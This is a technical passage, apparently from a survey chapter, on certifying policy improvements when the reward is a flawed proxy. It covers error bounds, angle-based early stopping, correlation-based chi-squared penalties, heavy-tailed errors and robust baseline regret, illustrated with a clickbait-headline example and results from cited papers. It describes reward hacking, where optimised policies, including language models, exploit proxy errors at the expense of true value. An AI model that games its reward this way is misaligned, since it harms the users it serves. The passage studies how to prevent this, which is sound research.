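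In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) deliberately shift control from an expert's policy to one trained to imitate it, gradually over several episodes. This gave stronger performance guarantees, and they tested the approach on a racing game and Mario Bros. In their setting, the learned policy is meant to replace the expert entirely. A site that relies on its baseline for safety needs a limit on the total distance from the original baseline, which a limit on each update does not provide.

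Several popular algorithms limit how much the policy changes in each update. In *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025), Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues trace two of them, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), back to conservative policy iteration. They point out that the original improvement guarantee needs accurate value estimates for essentially every state and action. Large problems force the algorithm to approximate those values, and the guarantee then often fails. Their own version includes the approximation errors in its lower bound on each step's improvement. But these are errors in predicting the given reward, so accounting for them does not help if that reward is wrong.

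### Small errors everywhere

A limit on the error in the reward can certify an improvement, which a limit on change alone cannot. The simplest such limit applies to the largest error. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, derive a proxy reward for language models from examples of good answers. For episodes of $H$ steps, with $G$ the total reward without discounting, they prove that

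$$G(\pi,R)-G(\pi_b,R)\;\ge\;G(\pi,\tilde R)-G(\pi_b,\tilde R)-2H\max_{s,a}\big|R(s,a)-\tilde R(s,a)\big|.$$

The proof starts from the gain identity. At each step, the probabilities of all state-action pairs sum to 1 under each policy, so the absolute differences between the two policies sum to at most 2. Over $H$ steps they sum to at most $2H$, and each difference is multiplied by a reward error no greater than the largest error.

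With 100 steps and a largest error of 0.01, the proxy gain must exceed 2 for the bound to certify an improvement. That gain is modest if every step earns between 0 and 1, since the total can reach 100. But if the only reward is 1 point for a correct final answer, the proxy gain cannot exceed 1, so the bound certifies nothing. An analyst who knew that errors occur only at the last step could reduce the required gain to 0.02.

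For language models, each token, or word fragment, counts as a step. Li, Vu and colleagues allow answers of up to 1,024 tokens. At that length, with an error of 0.01 per token, the theorem would require a proxy gain of more than 20 to guarantee improvement. Their trained models did improve, with win rates of 55% to 67% against the models they started from, as judged by GPT-4o. This evidence comes from a second evaluator and does not depend on the theorem.

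The bound is more pessimistic than it needs to be. It allows for a complete change of behaviour at every step, and it ignores the fact that uniform errors cancel. Wahi's argument avoids both problems. If all the errors $\tilde R-R$ lie in an interval of width $M$, then in terms of the normalised return $J$,

$$J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_b,R)\;\ge\;J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_b,\tilde R)-M\cdot\mathrm{TV}(\mu_\pi,\mu_b),$$

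where TV is the total variation distance between the occupancy measures. An analyst can combine this with a safe policy improvement certificate. If a method shows with 95% confidence that the proxy gain is at least 0.3, and $M\cdot\mathrm{TV}$ is at most 0.2, then the true gain is at least 0.1 with the same confidence. The 95% does not cover the possibility that the analyst has the wrong $M$.

For clicks, $M$ is 3. The bound for always showing Misleading is 1.48 − 3 × 0.98 = −1.46, which is exactly the true change. But the bound can't certify any policy on the news site, not even always showing Informative. Clicks range from 0 to 2, so they can rise by at most 2 × TV, while the bound subtracts 3 × TV for error. Changing the policy less doesn't help, because both amounts shrink in proportion. The bound can certify a policy only if the errors have a narrower range than the proxy reward.

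The location of the errors also matters. Wahi computes an example with five possible outputs, a baseline with a true reward of 0.31, and two proxies. One proxy overrates two outputs that the baseline rarely produces. Optimising this proxy within a restricted family of policies raised the true reward to 0.60, while best-of-$n$ sampling left it near 0.10 at $n = 4{,}096$. The restriction helped because it kept the policy from concentrating on the rare, overrated outputs.

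The other proxy overrates the output that the baseline already produces half the time. With this proxy, the restricted family lowered the true reward to 0.04 while raising the proxy reward from 0.75 to 0.87. Staying close to the baseline therefore gives little protection when the proxy overrates outputs that the baseline already produces often.

### Small errors on average

Nobody can check the reward of every state and action, so developers usually measure a learned reward's average error on data from an existing policy. A low average error does not limit the loss after optimisation. If the baseline showed the headline Misleading on one visit in 10,000, the average error of clicks would fall from 0.06 to 0.0003, but a policy that always showed that headline would still have an error of 3.

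Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study this problem for methods that select among a language model's answers. They measure the proxy's quality by its mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on the model's own answers, and they compare the selected answers with those of a better policy $\pi^\star$. Let $C$ be a limit on the average, over the answers that $\pi^\star$ gives, of how many times likelier $\pi^\star$ is than the original model to give that answer. For any selection method and any achievable $C$ of at least 16, they construct a true reward, a proxy with that error and a policy $\pi^\star$ such that the method falls short of $\pi^\star$ by at least

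$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With a root-mean-square error of 0.05, the shortfall is at least 0.125 when $C$ is 100 and 0.5 when $C$ is 1,600. The average error is the same in both cases, but the original model more rarely gives the answers that matter when $C$ is 1,600.

For best-of-$N$ sampling, Huang and colleagues prove a two-part upper bound on the shortfall. One part shrinks roughly as $1/N$, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt N$, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a bad answer that the proxy overrates. They also construct cases where the shortfall grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt N$, apart from logarithmic factors.

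The headlines show the same pattern. Suppose the site draws $N$ headlines at random in the baseline's proportions and shows the one with the highest click score:

| Headlines drawn | Clicks | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 1.28 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 1.87 | −0.73 |

Four draws usually include Informative and seldom include Misleading. With 16 draws, the result is already slightly worse than the baseline. The proxy's average error on baseline data is 0.06 however many draws the site takes, so the site could not have used that error to decide to stop at four.

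In an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy also rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while the proxy score stayed high. They note that the best number of samples may be impossible to know in advance, especially for an individual question.

### A limited angle between the rewards

Karwowski and colleagues limit the direction of the error instead of its size. They treat rewards as directions in the space of occupancy measures and remove any part of each reward that can't affect a comparison between policies, such as a constant added to every headline's reward. They then measure the angle between what remains of the proxy and of the true reward. At 0 degrees, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

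Suppose the angle is at most $\theta$, for some $\theta$ below 90 degrees. Then switching from policy $\pi_A$ to policy $\pi_B$ cannot lower the true return if

$$\frac{J(\pi_B,\tilde R)-J(\pi_A,\tilde R)}{\lVert\mu_{\pi_B}-\mu_{\pi_A}\rVert}\;\ge\;\sin\theta\;\lVert\tilde R\rVert.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares, and $\lVert\tilde R\rVert$ is the length of the proxy after the removal. If the ratio on the left is any smaller, some true reward within the angle $\theta$ makes the switch harmful.

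To see why, let $\varphi$ be the angle between the switch and the proxy's direction. A high ratio means a small $\varphi$. The angle between the switch and the true reward's direction is at most $\varphi+\theta$, so the true return does not fall as long as this sum is no more than 90 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues state the theorem for angles up to 180 degrees, but it fails above 90. The sine decreases beyond that point, so the test would become easier to pass as the proxy got worse.

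The better proxy for the news site, which scores Informative 1 and the other two headlines 0, is at an angle of 30 degrees to the true reward. Its length after the removal is 0.82, so the ratio has to be at least 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. The test separates two policies that both beat the baseline on this proxy:

| New policy | Proxy gain | Ratio | Passes at 30 degrees | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
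| Always Informative | 0.52 | 0.72 | yes | 0.54 |
| Half Informative, half Misleading | 0.02 | 0.03 | no | −0.46 |

The range of this proxy's errors is 1, so the total variation bound puts the change in true reward from always showing Informative at no less than 0.52 − 1 × 0.52 = 0, which also rules out a loss.

The same inequality gives a rule for when to stop optimising. Karwowski and colleagues analyse steepest ascent, which moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest, and they expect most training algorithms to follow a similar path. A policy that starts inside the polytope of possible occupancy measures first moves straight in the proxy's direction, and if the angle is below 90 degrees, the true return also rises.

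When the path eventually hits a face, it has to turn and follow that face, gaining less proxy return per unit of distance. Each new face turns the path again, and the true return may begin to fall after any of these turns. This explains why a drop becomes more likely with stronger optimisation and with a larger angle.

The rule is to stop before the first step whose ratio of proxy gain to distance is below $\sin\theta\,\lVert\tilde R\rVert$. If the ratio declines along the path, as it does under steepest ascent, the stopping point has the best worst-case true return of any policy on it. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, so implementations should follow the corollary in the text.

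With the better proxy, steepest ascent from the site's baseline first increases Informative's share by taking equally from Plain and Misleading. Once Misleading reaches zero, the path turns and moves the rest of Plain's share to Informative. At the turn, the ratio falls from 0.82 to 0.71. It never drops below 0.41, so the rule allows the site to reach the best policy.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the true return eventually fell in 19.3% of cases without early stopping and never fell with it. The 30,400 data points came from grids, cliffs, trees and random environments, and each proxy blended the true reward with a second random reward.

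Early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, though it lost less when the angle was small. The rule stops as soon as any reward within the angle could fall, even though most of them would keep rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. Where a missed improvement is about as bad as a decline, losing this much reward to prevent a drop in one case out of five may not be worthwhile.

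These experiments also favoured the method because Karwowski and colleagues knew both rewards, and so could calculate the exact angle between them, and because optimisation started from a random policy. A trusted baseline that never takes certain actions already lies on the surface of the solid, so the true return may not rise even at the start of optimisation. The test for a single switch still works from any baseline.

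Outside an experiment, someone has to estimate the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on the amount of data used to learn the reward, or on expert judgements of the true reward. Overestimating the angle only makes the method more cautious, but underestimating it can lead to an outcome as bad as with no stopping rule.

Clicks are at an angle of 120 degrees to true value, so this method can't certify any policy change based on them. The angle gives all three headlines equal weight, so it can exceed 90 degrees even though clicks and value are positively correlated under the baseline. If the site wrongly assumed an angle of 60 degrees, it would certify the worst available policy, which is always showing Misleading. Switching to that policy has a ratio of 1.23, just above the required 1.22. Switching to always showing Informative has a ratio of 0.67 and would fail.

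## Guarantees from correlation under the baseline policy

The ordinary correlation between clicks and true value, about 0.69, weights each headline by how often the baseline shows it, whereas the angle between them weights all headlines equally. Laidlaw and colleagues use this correlation to define a reasonable proxy and to derive a lower bound on the true gain. The correlation is enough to certify a switch to always showing Informative, but the angle and the range of the errors are not.

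### Correlated proxies

Suppose we draw state-action pairs as often as the baseline visits them and note both rewards for each pair. Let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards in this sample. The correlation is

$$r=\mathbb E_{\mu_b}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_b,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_b,R)}{\sigma_R}\right].$$

Laidlaw and colleagues call $\tilde R$ an $r$-correlated proxy if $r$ is positive. Such a proxy is hackable if a policy optimal for it has a lower true return than the baseline. Clicks are therefore both a correlated and a hackable proxy.

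Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. But the definition allows errors of any size where the baseline policy rarely or never goes. In the traffic simulation, the policy that maximised average speed permanently stopped a car on the highway on-ramp. Highway traffic then moved freely, but the drivers stuck behind the car had commutes that grew without limit.

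A learned reward that is accurate on baseline data also qualifies as a correlated proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if its mean squared error on that data is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, its correlation $r$ with the true reward is at least $1-\epsilon$. For clicks, the mean squared error is 0.02 × 3² = 0.18 and the true reward's variance is 0.288, so $\epsilon$ = 0.625 and the correlation is at least 0.375.

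### From a covariance to two bounds

Let $w(s,a)=\mu_\pi(s,a)/\mu_b(s,a)$ be the factor by which the new policy changes how often a pair occurs. If the new policy only does things that the baseline sometimes does, the average of $w$ under the baseline is 1, and

$$J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_b,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_b(s,a)\big(w(s,a)-1\big)R(s,a)=\mathrm{Cov}_{\mu_b}(w,R).$$

The true gain is the covariance, under the baseline, between the true reward and the change in frequency. The proxy gain is likewise the covariance between $w$ and the proxy reward. The variance of $w$ under the baseline is the chi-squared divergence,

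$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_b(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_b(s,a)}.$$

Three quantities now vary over the baseline's behaviour: $w$, the proxy reward and the true reward. The two rewards have correlation $r$. If $z$ is the proxy gain divided by $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, then $w$ and the proxy have correlation $q=z/\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The sign of the true gain depends on the third correlation, between $w$ and the true reward.

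Correlation does not carry over automatically. Two quantities can both correlate positively with a third and negatively with each other. But the remaining correlation cannot be lower than $rq-\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-q^2)}$, and multiplying this by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ gives

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_b,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\; r z-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-z^2}.$$

Liu and colleagues proved this bound differently in 2026. They fixed the true reward's mean, standard deviation and correlation with the proxy, then solved for the reward function that is worst for the new policy. That reward function meets the bound exactly, so no tighter bound is possible from the same information.

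The earlier bound, from Laidlaw and colleagues, is

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_b,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(z-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The proof starts by standardising both rewards and subtracting $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance $1-r^2$ under the baseline. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can change the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the bound.

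The two bounds become positive at the same point. The earlier one is positive when $z>\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. For a positive $z$, the later one is positive when $r^2z^2>(1-r^2)(\chi^2-z^2)$, which simplifies to the same condition. In terms of correlations, the condition is

$$r^2+q^2>1.$$

Both bounds therefore certify the same policies. The later bound guarantees a larger gain, but never more than twice as large. If $r$ and $q$ are the cosines of two angles, the condition requires the angles to add up to less than 90 degrees. The test of Karwowski and colleagues has the same requirement, but here each pair is weighted by its frequency under the baseline.

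The standard deviation $\sigma_R$ affects only the size of the guaranteed gain. To show that there is a gain, an analyst needs the proxy gain, the divergence and $r$.

### The headlines

The simplest way to use a correlated proxy is to raise each headline's probability in proportion to its standardised click score:

$$\mu_\pi=\mu_b\left(1+0.5\,\frac{\tilde R-0.52}{0.538}\right).$$

With the factor of 0.5, the new policy shows Plain on 26% of visits, Informative on 69% and Misleading on 5%. Here $w$ is perfectly correlated with the proxy, so $q=1$ and any positive $r$ satisfies the condition.

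| New policy | $\chi^2$ | Proxy gain | Earlier bound | Later bound | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% Plain, 69% Informative, 5% Misleading | 0.25 | 0.269 | 0.109 | 0.187 | 0.187 |
| 92% Informative, 8% Misleading | 1.07 | 0.557 | 0.225 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| Always Informative | 1.08 | 0.48 | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.54 |
| Always Misleading | 49 | 1.48 | −1.77 | −1.46 | −1.46 |

Both bounds certify the policy that always shows Informative. Neither certifies the policy that always shows Misleading, which has by far the largest proxy gain but shows a rare headline 50 times as often as the baseline does, making the divergence very large.

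The policy in the second row takes the same reweighting as far as possible, until Plain is never shown. It has the largest guaranteed gain of any policy, although always showing Informative is actually better. It also shows Misleading almost four times as often as the baseline, because the correlation does not reveal which headline contains the error. If Plain were worth 0.20, Informative 0.59 and Misleading 3.97, the mean, the standard deviation and the correlation with clicks would all be unchanged. Misleading would then be the best headline, so a policy that has to do well in both cases sometimes shows it.

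Laidlaw and colleagues turn their bound into a training objective, the proxy return minus a penalty:

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

In effect, training lowers the reward of each state-action pair by $\lambda w/\sqrt{\chi^2}$. For clicks, $\lambda$ is 0.387. If the site always showed Misleading, training would deduct 0.387 × 50 / 7 = 2.76 from that headline's reward, lowering it from 2 to −0.76. Informative would keep its reward of 1, so training would move the policy away from Misleading.

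### Gains that the bounds miss

A policy can improve both rewards and still fail the test. Laidlaw and colleagues construct such a case for every correlation between 0 and 1. At a correlation of 0.5, their construction is equivalent to a website where one visitor in three always gets a fixed page and the other two see either story A or story B. The baseline shows A and B equally often, so A, B and the fixed page each make up a third of visits.

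| | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Story A | 2 | 1 |
| Story B | 1 | −1 |
| Fixed page | 0 | 0 |

Always showing A instead of B raises the proxy return by 1/3 and the true return by 2/3, but the later bound is −1/3 and the earlier one is even lower. Much of the proxy's variation is between the stories and the fixed page. The ideal reweighting would make the fixed page appear less often, which no policy can do.

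In a one-off decision like this, the analyst can fix the problem by measuring both rewards relative to their averages for each type of visitor, which does not change any comparison between policies. The correlation then becomes 1, and the bound equals the true gain of 2/3.

The remedy does not carry over to sequential problems, where actions affect which states come next. A policy controls occupancies only through its actions, so it can't set each one independently. For example, a robot can't spend more time in a room without also passing through the door more often. It may therefore be impossible to reweight occupancies in proportion to the proxy score, and all achievable policies may have a $q$ that is too low. For every correlation, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct an environment where the bound can be positive, so the correlation alone does not determine whether a certificate is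 possible.

### Five test environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in the traffic simulation and four other environments:

- In a pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In a simulation of diabetes patients, the policy doses insulin. The true reward measures the risk to health, and the proxy gives priority to the cost of the insulin.
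- A language model is trained on the scores of a small reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the baseline, and optimising the proxy without a penalty brought the true return far below the baseline's. The table gives the median true return over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

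| Environment | Baseline | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

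The KL penalty on action probabilities is the usual one for language models. The chi-squared penalty did better in every environment, though only slightly for the language model. In traffic and insulin dosing, it achieved more than 80% of the improvement achieved by the policy trained on the true reward, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation.

These results use the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that well would have little need for the proxy. The results also depend heavily on the strength chosen. For insulin, a penalty five times stronger than the best gave −113.3 and one four times weaker gave −93.3, both well below the baseline. In traffic, a quarter of the best strength gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty.

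In principle, the formula for $\lambda$ removes the need to tune it. But in the traffic, insulin dosing and grid world experiments, the best value was about a fifth of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, which the formula would give only for a correlation of about 0.98. The experiments therefore support this kind of penalty better than they support the formula for its strength. They also measure the true return rather than the bound, so the theorem may not be able to certify a policy that did well in them.

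### Worst-case results

Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise the later bound directly, in the same five environments. They then calculated how each policy would do under the worst reward function with the assumed correlation. The results are in standard deviations of the true reward, and the baseline scores 0. The "better-estimated" version of the earlier method is their own variant, which gives the network that estimates $w$ more thorough training.

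| Environment | Assumed correlation | Earlier method | Earlier method, better-estimated | Max-min method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 0.9 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 0.4 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |

The new method has a much better worst case than the original in most of the environments. But every number in the table is negative, so none of these policies is certified to improve on the baseline at the assumed correlation. Copying the baseline scores 0, so an exact solution would score at least 0. The negative results therefore also show that training stopped well short of the best policy for its own objective.

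Under the true reward, all five max-min policies beat the baseline. The earlier method did better than the max-min method on the traffic, tomato and language model tasks, but it fell below the baseline in the pandemic simulation. A policy with a bad worst case can still do well, and correlation between the proxy and the true reward doesn't rule out a bad result.

The very large losses come from policies that diverge far from the baseline, since the worst case can't be lower than $-\sqrt{\chi^2}$. A score of −268 implies a chi-squared divergence of at least about 72,000. Some of the policies also visited state-action pairs that the baseline never visited. The correlation doesn't limit the reward there, so Liu and colleagues left those visits out of the worst-case figures. In the grid world, the earlier method's policy spent 0.025% of its time on such pairs. If the reward on those pairs could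 be as low as −10,000, the policy's worst case would be lower by another 2.5.

Estimating $w$ adds further error. On the news site, $w$ is the ratio of two known probabilities. Over many steps, both methods train a network to tell the new policy's behaviour from the baseline's and read the ratio off its output. Liu and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it can take 16 times the data. They suspect that the network may have missed rare events in the pandemic and insulin simulations, where it detected no behaviour that was absent from the baseline. A certificate would need an upper confidence limit on the divergence, which this kind of estimate does not provide.

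More knowledge of the true reward can make the worst case positive. Liu and colleagues also assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights, and trained policies under that assumption. When they used the proxy's features, the guaranteed gain was 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation. In each environment, the true reward includes one feature that the proxy lacks. When they used the true reward's features instead, the same policies scored −0.12 and −0.17.

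### Small changes over many steps

It is easier to compare two policies' action probabilities in each state than to compare their occupancies. But small differences in action probabilities can add up to large differences in the states the policies visit, as on the narrow bridge. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in the insulin simulation with a policy that mostly acts like the baseline but is somewhat more likely to give slightly less insulin. Over time, the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

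They also prove that no penalty on the average difference between action probabilities can guarantee an improvement, whichever standard divergence and scaling it uses. Their proof uses a good state that a policy can leave for a permanently bad one. Suppose the discount factor is 0.999, the correlation is 0.5, and the probability of leaving the good state at each step is 0.1% under the baseline and 0.2% under the new policy. The KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions in that state is less than 0.0004. But the time spent in the good state falls by a third, and the true return falls by 0.083 standard deviations while the proxy return rises by the same amount.

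If the discount factor is closer to 1 and exits are correspondingly rarer, the difference in actions shrinks towards zero while the loss stays about the same. So for any fixed penalty of this kind, there is an environment where the penalty is too small to outweigh the proxy gain. The change does show up in the occupancies, whose chi-squared divergence of about 0.028 is enough to make both bounds negative.

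The distinction disappears for a language model that writes one answer to one prompt, because the answer is a single action and the policy does not affect which prompt the model gets. It matters for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, since each action affects what the agent faces next.

### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

Chi-squared divergence is the average of the ratio $w$ over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1, while KL divergence is the average of $\log w$. For a policy that always shows Misleading, the KL divergence is log 50, or 3.9, and the chi-squared divergence is 49. If the baseline showed that headline on only one visit in 10,000, the KL divergence would rise to 9.2 and the chi-squared divergence to 9,999. The correlation between clicks and value would then be 0.998, but both bounds for a switch to always showing Misleading would still be negative.

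The difference is greatest when the reward has a heavy tail, one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case there are policies with an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the baseline as small as you like. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the proxy and the true value has a light tail, such policies gain almost no true value.

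The policy moves a little probability to extremely high scores. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ under the baseline. The new policy gives such scores a total probability of $10/t$, which raises the average by about 10 or more:

| Threshold $t$ | Baseline probability | New probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
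| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million |

As the threshold rises, the KL divergence falls towards zero, so even a strict KL limit would allow the change, but the chi-squared divergence grows without limit. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as in the proof of the earlier bound, the average error can rise by at most its standard deviation under the baseline times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This requires only that the variance be finite, however heavy the tail. If the variance is infinite, the protection fails too. For example, with a tail of $t^{-1.5}$, the chi-squared divergence of the same shift also falls towards zero.

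Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty can work when the errors have a light tail and are independent of the true value. If the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty then raises the expected true value without limit. Without independence, this can fail. In one of their examples, the true value follows a standard normal distribution, and only options with a true value between −1 and 1 have errors, which are normal with mean zero. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores brings the expected true value no higher than about 1, because the top scores come from mediocre options with large errors.

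"Catastrophic Goodhart" (2024) tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The scores of ordinary model-written text looked light-tailed. The paper also reports a search for text with unusually high scores, but using the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. It concludes that heavy tails probably did not explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues had found, and suggests that the errors depend on the true value.

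The theorem shows that harmful policies exist within a small KL divergence, but not that training finds them. Later language model experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues give some practical support for the chi-squared penalty. It kept the median true score above the baseline's over a hundredfold range of strengths, while the KL penalty did so at only two of the nine strengths tested, about a factor of three apart. GPT-4o mini also compared the baseline's answers with those of models trained with each penalty at its best strength. The five models trained with the chi-squared penalty won 52% to 54% of comparisons. The five trained with the KL penalty had a median win rate of 51.5%, but one won only 12%. The models were small, and the experiments did not establish whether heavy tails caused the failure.

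### Estimating the correlation

Everything so far assumes that $r$ is known. Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of the baseline's behaviour and estimating $r$ from that sample. They would compute a confidence interval with Fisher's transformation, a standard method for correlations, and use its lower end. This has an advantage over a limit on the largest error because the analyst doesn't have to check every possible situation.

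The news site does not need a very precise estimate of the correlation. A correlation above 0.52 is enough to certify the policy that always shows Informative, while the policy that always shows Misleading would require a correlation above 0.92. The actual value, 0.69, lies between these thresholds. If the site has a 95% certificate for the proxy gain and a 95% lower limit for the correlation, the combined conclusion holds with at least 90% confidence.

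But the lower limit can be wrong much more than 5% of the time. Suppose the site labels 100 randomly chosen visits. The chance that none of them shows Misleading is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. If none does, the estimated correlation is 1, because clicks and value agree exactly on the other two headlines. Fisher's transformation of 1 is infinite, so it gives no usable interval. With $r=1$, the penalty term disappears from both bounds, and they certify every policy that raises clicks, including always showing Misleading.

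There is another 27% chance that exactly one of the 100 visits shows Misleading. The estimate is then about 0.84, and the lower end of the 95% interval is about 0.76, still above the true correlation. So the whole interval is too high about 40% of the time. The method assumes roughly normal data, and a rare headline with a large error makes the data far from normal. Heavy-tailed errors make this problem worse, because the correlation then depends mostly on a few cases that the sample will probably miss.

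The site would need 149 labels to have a 95% chance of seeing Misleading at least once. If the baseline showed it on one visit in 10,000, the site would need about 30,000. It would need far fewer if it labelled some visits for each headline and weighted the results by how often the baseline shows each one. That works with three headlines, but in a large problem nobody knows in advance which rare cases matter. Labelling what the new policy would choose is a more direct way to find them.

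Labelling more of the baseline's behaviour cannot help with actions the baseline never takes. If the site had never shown Misleading, the correlation between clicks and value would be 1, and labelling every visit in the log would confirm it. But the divergence for a policy that shows Misleading would be infinite, so the bounds would not apply. A correlation under the baseline can therefore certify a policy that changes how often the baseline's actions are taken, but not one that adds new actions.

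## Improvement under every reward in a set of candidates

The max-min method of Liu and colleagues has to guard against every reward function with the assumed correlation, including some that nobody would seriously propose. People who know the problem can often narrow down the possibilities. The news site's editors might be sure, for example, that the true reward is clicks, value to the reader or some blend of the two. The reward functions they consider possible form a candidate reward set $\mathcal C$, and the site can look for the policy whose smallest gain over the baseline, across all the candidates, is largest:

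$$v^*=\max_\pi\;\min_{R\in\mathcal C}\;\big(J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_b,R)\big).$$

This is the robust baseline regret of Petrik and colleagues, with rewards in place of transition models. As before, keeping the baseline policy gives a gain of 0, so $v^*$ is never negative. If the true reward is in the set, the chosen policy's true gain is at least $v^*$.

| Headline | Baseline share | Clicks | Value | Reversed clicks |
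|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Informative | 48% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Misleading | 2% | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the set contains only clicks and value. Replacing Plain with Informative raises both returns, so the best policy never shows Plain. A policy that shows Misleading on a share $m$ of visits and Informative on the rest gains $0.48+m$ in clicks and $0.54-2m$ in value. The smaller gain is largest when the two are equal, at $m=0.02$. The best policy therefore shows Informative on 98% of visits and Misleading on 2%, and gains 0.50 under both candidates.

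SPIBB produced the same policy from the small log because Misleading was rare there. Here the policy keeps Misleading at the baseline's 2% because the candidate rewards assign it different values, and a larger log would not remove that difference. The gain of 0.50 also holds whatever Misleading is worth, since Misleading's share is the same under both the policy and the baseline.

Suppose an editor suspects that readers mainly want short headlines, and adds reversed clicks to the set. Any gain in clicks is an equal loss in reversed clicks, so no policy can gain under both, and $v^*$ falls to zero.

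### When the certified gain is positive

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved for two-player games in 1928, shows exactly when $v^*$ is positive. In this case one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the reward. Let $\mathrm{conv}\,\mathcal C$ be the set of all weighted averages of the candidates. The theorem implies that

$$v^*=\min_{R\in\mathrm{conv}\,\mathcal C}\;\max_\pi\;\big(J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_b,R)\big).$$

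Including the averages does not lower the worst-case gain, because the gain under an average reward is the average of the gains, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. On the right-hand side, the policy is chosen after the reward is fixed, so the largest possible gain is zero if the baseline is optimal for that reward and positive otherwise. So $v^*$ is positive exactly when the baseline is not optimal for any weighted average of the candidates.

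This needs two convex and compact sets, where compact means closed and bounded. With finitely many states and actions, the achievable occupancy measures form such a set if policies may randomise. The candidate set must be compact, and including all weighted averages of the candidates makes it convex. To see why closedness matters, suppose each candidate pays $x$ for Informative and nothing for the other headlines, where $x$ can be any positive number up to 1. Always showing Informative gains $0.52x$, which is positive for every candidate, but $x$ can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed positive gain is guaranteed.

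Plain has a reward of 0 and Informative has a reward of 1 under every weighted average of clicks and value. The baseline shows both, so it can't be optimal for any of these averages. The least favourable average gives clicks a weight of 2/3 and value 1/3. Informative and Misleading then both have a reward of 1, so the baseline gets 0.50 and the best policy gets 1, again a gain of 0.50.

If the set includes reversed clicks, the equal-weight average of clicks and reversed clicks is 1 for every headline. Every policy, including the baseline, is optimal for that average, so no policy can improve on the baseline under both rewards. Checking the candidates one at a time would miss this, because the baseline is not optimal for clicks, value or reversed clicks alone.

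### Computing and testing the policy

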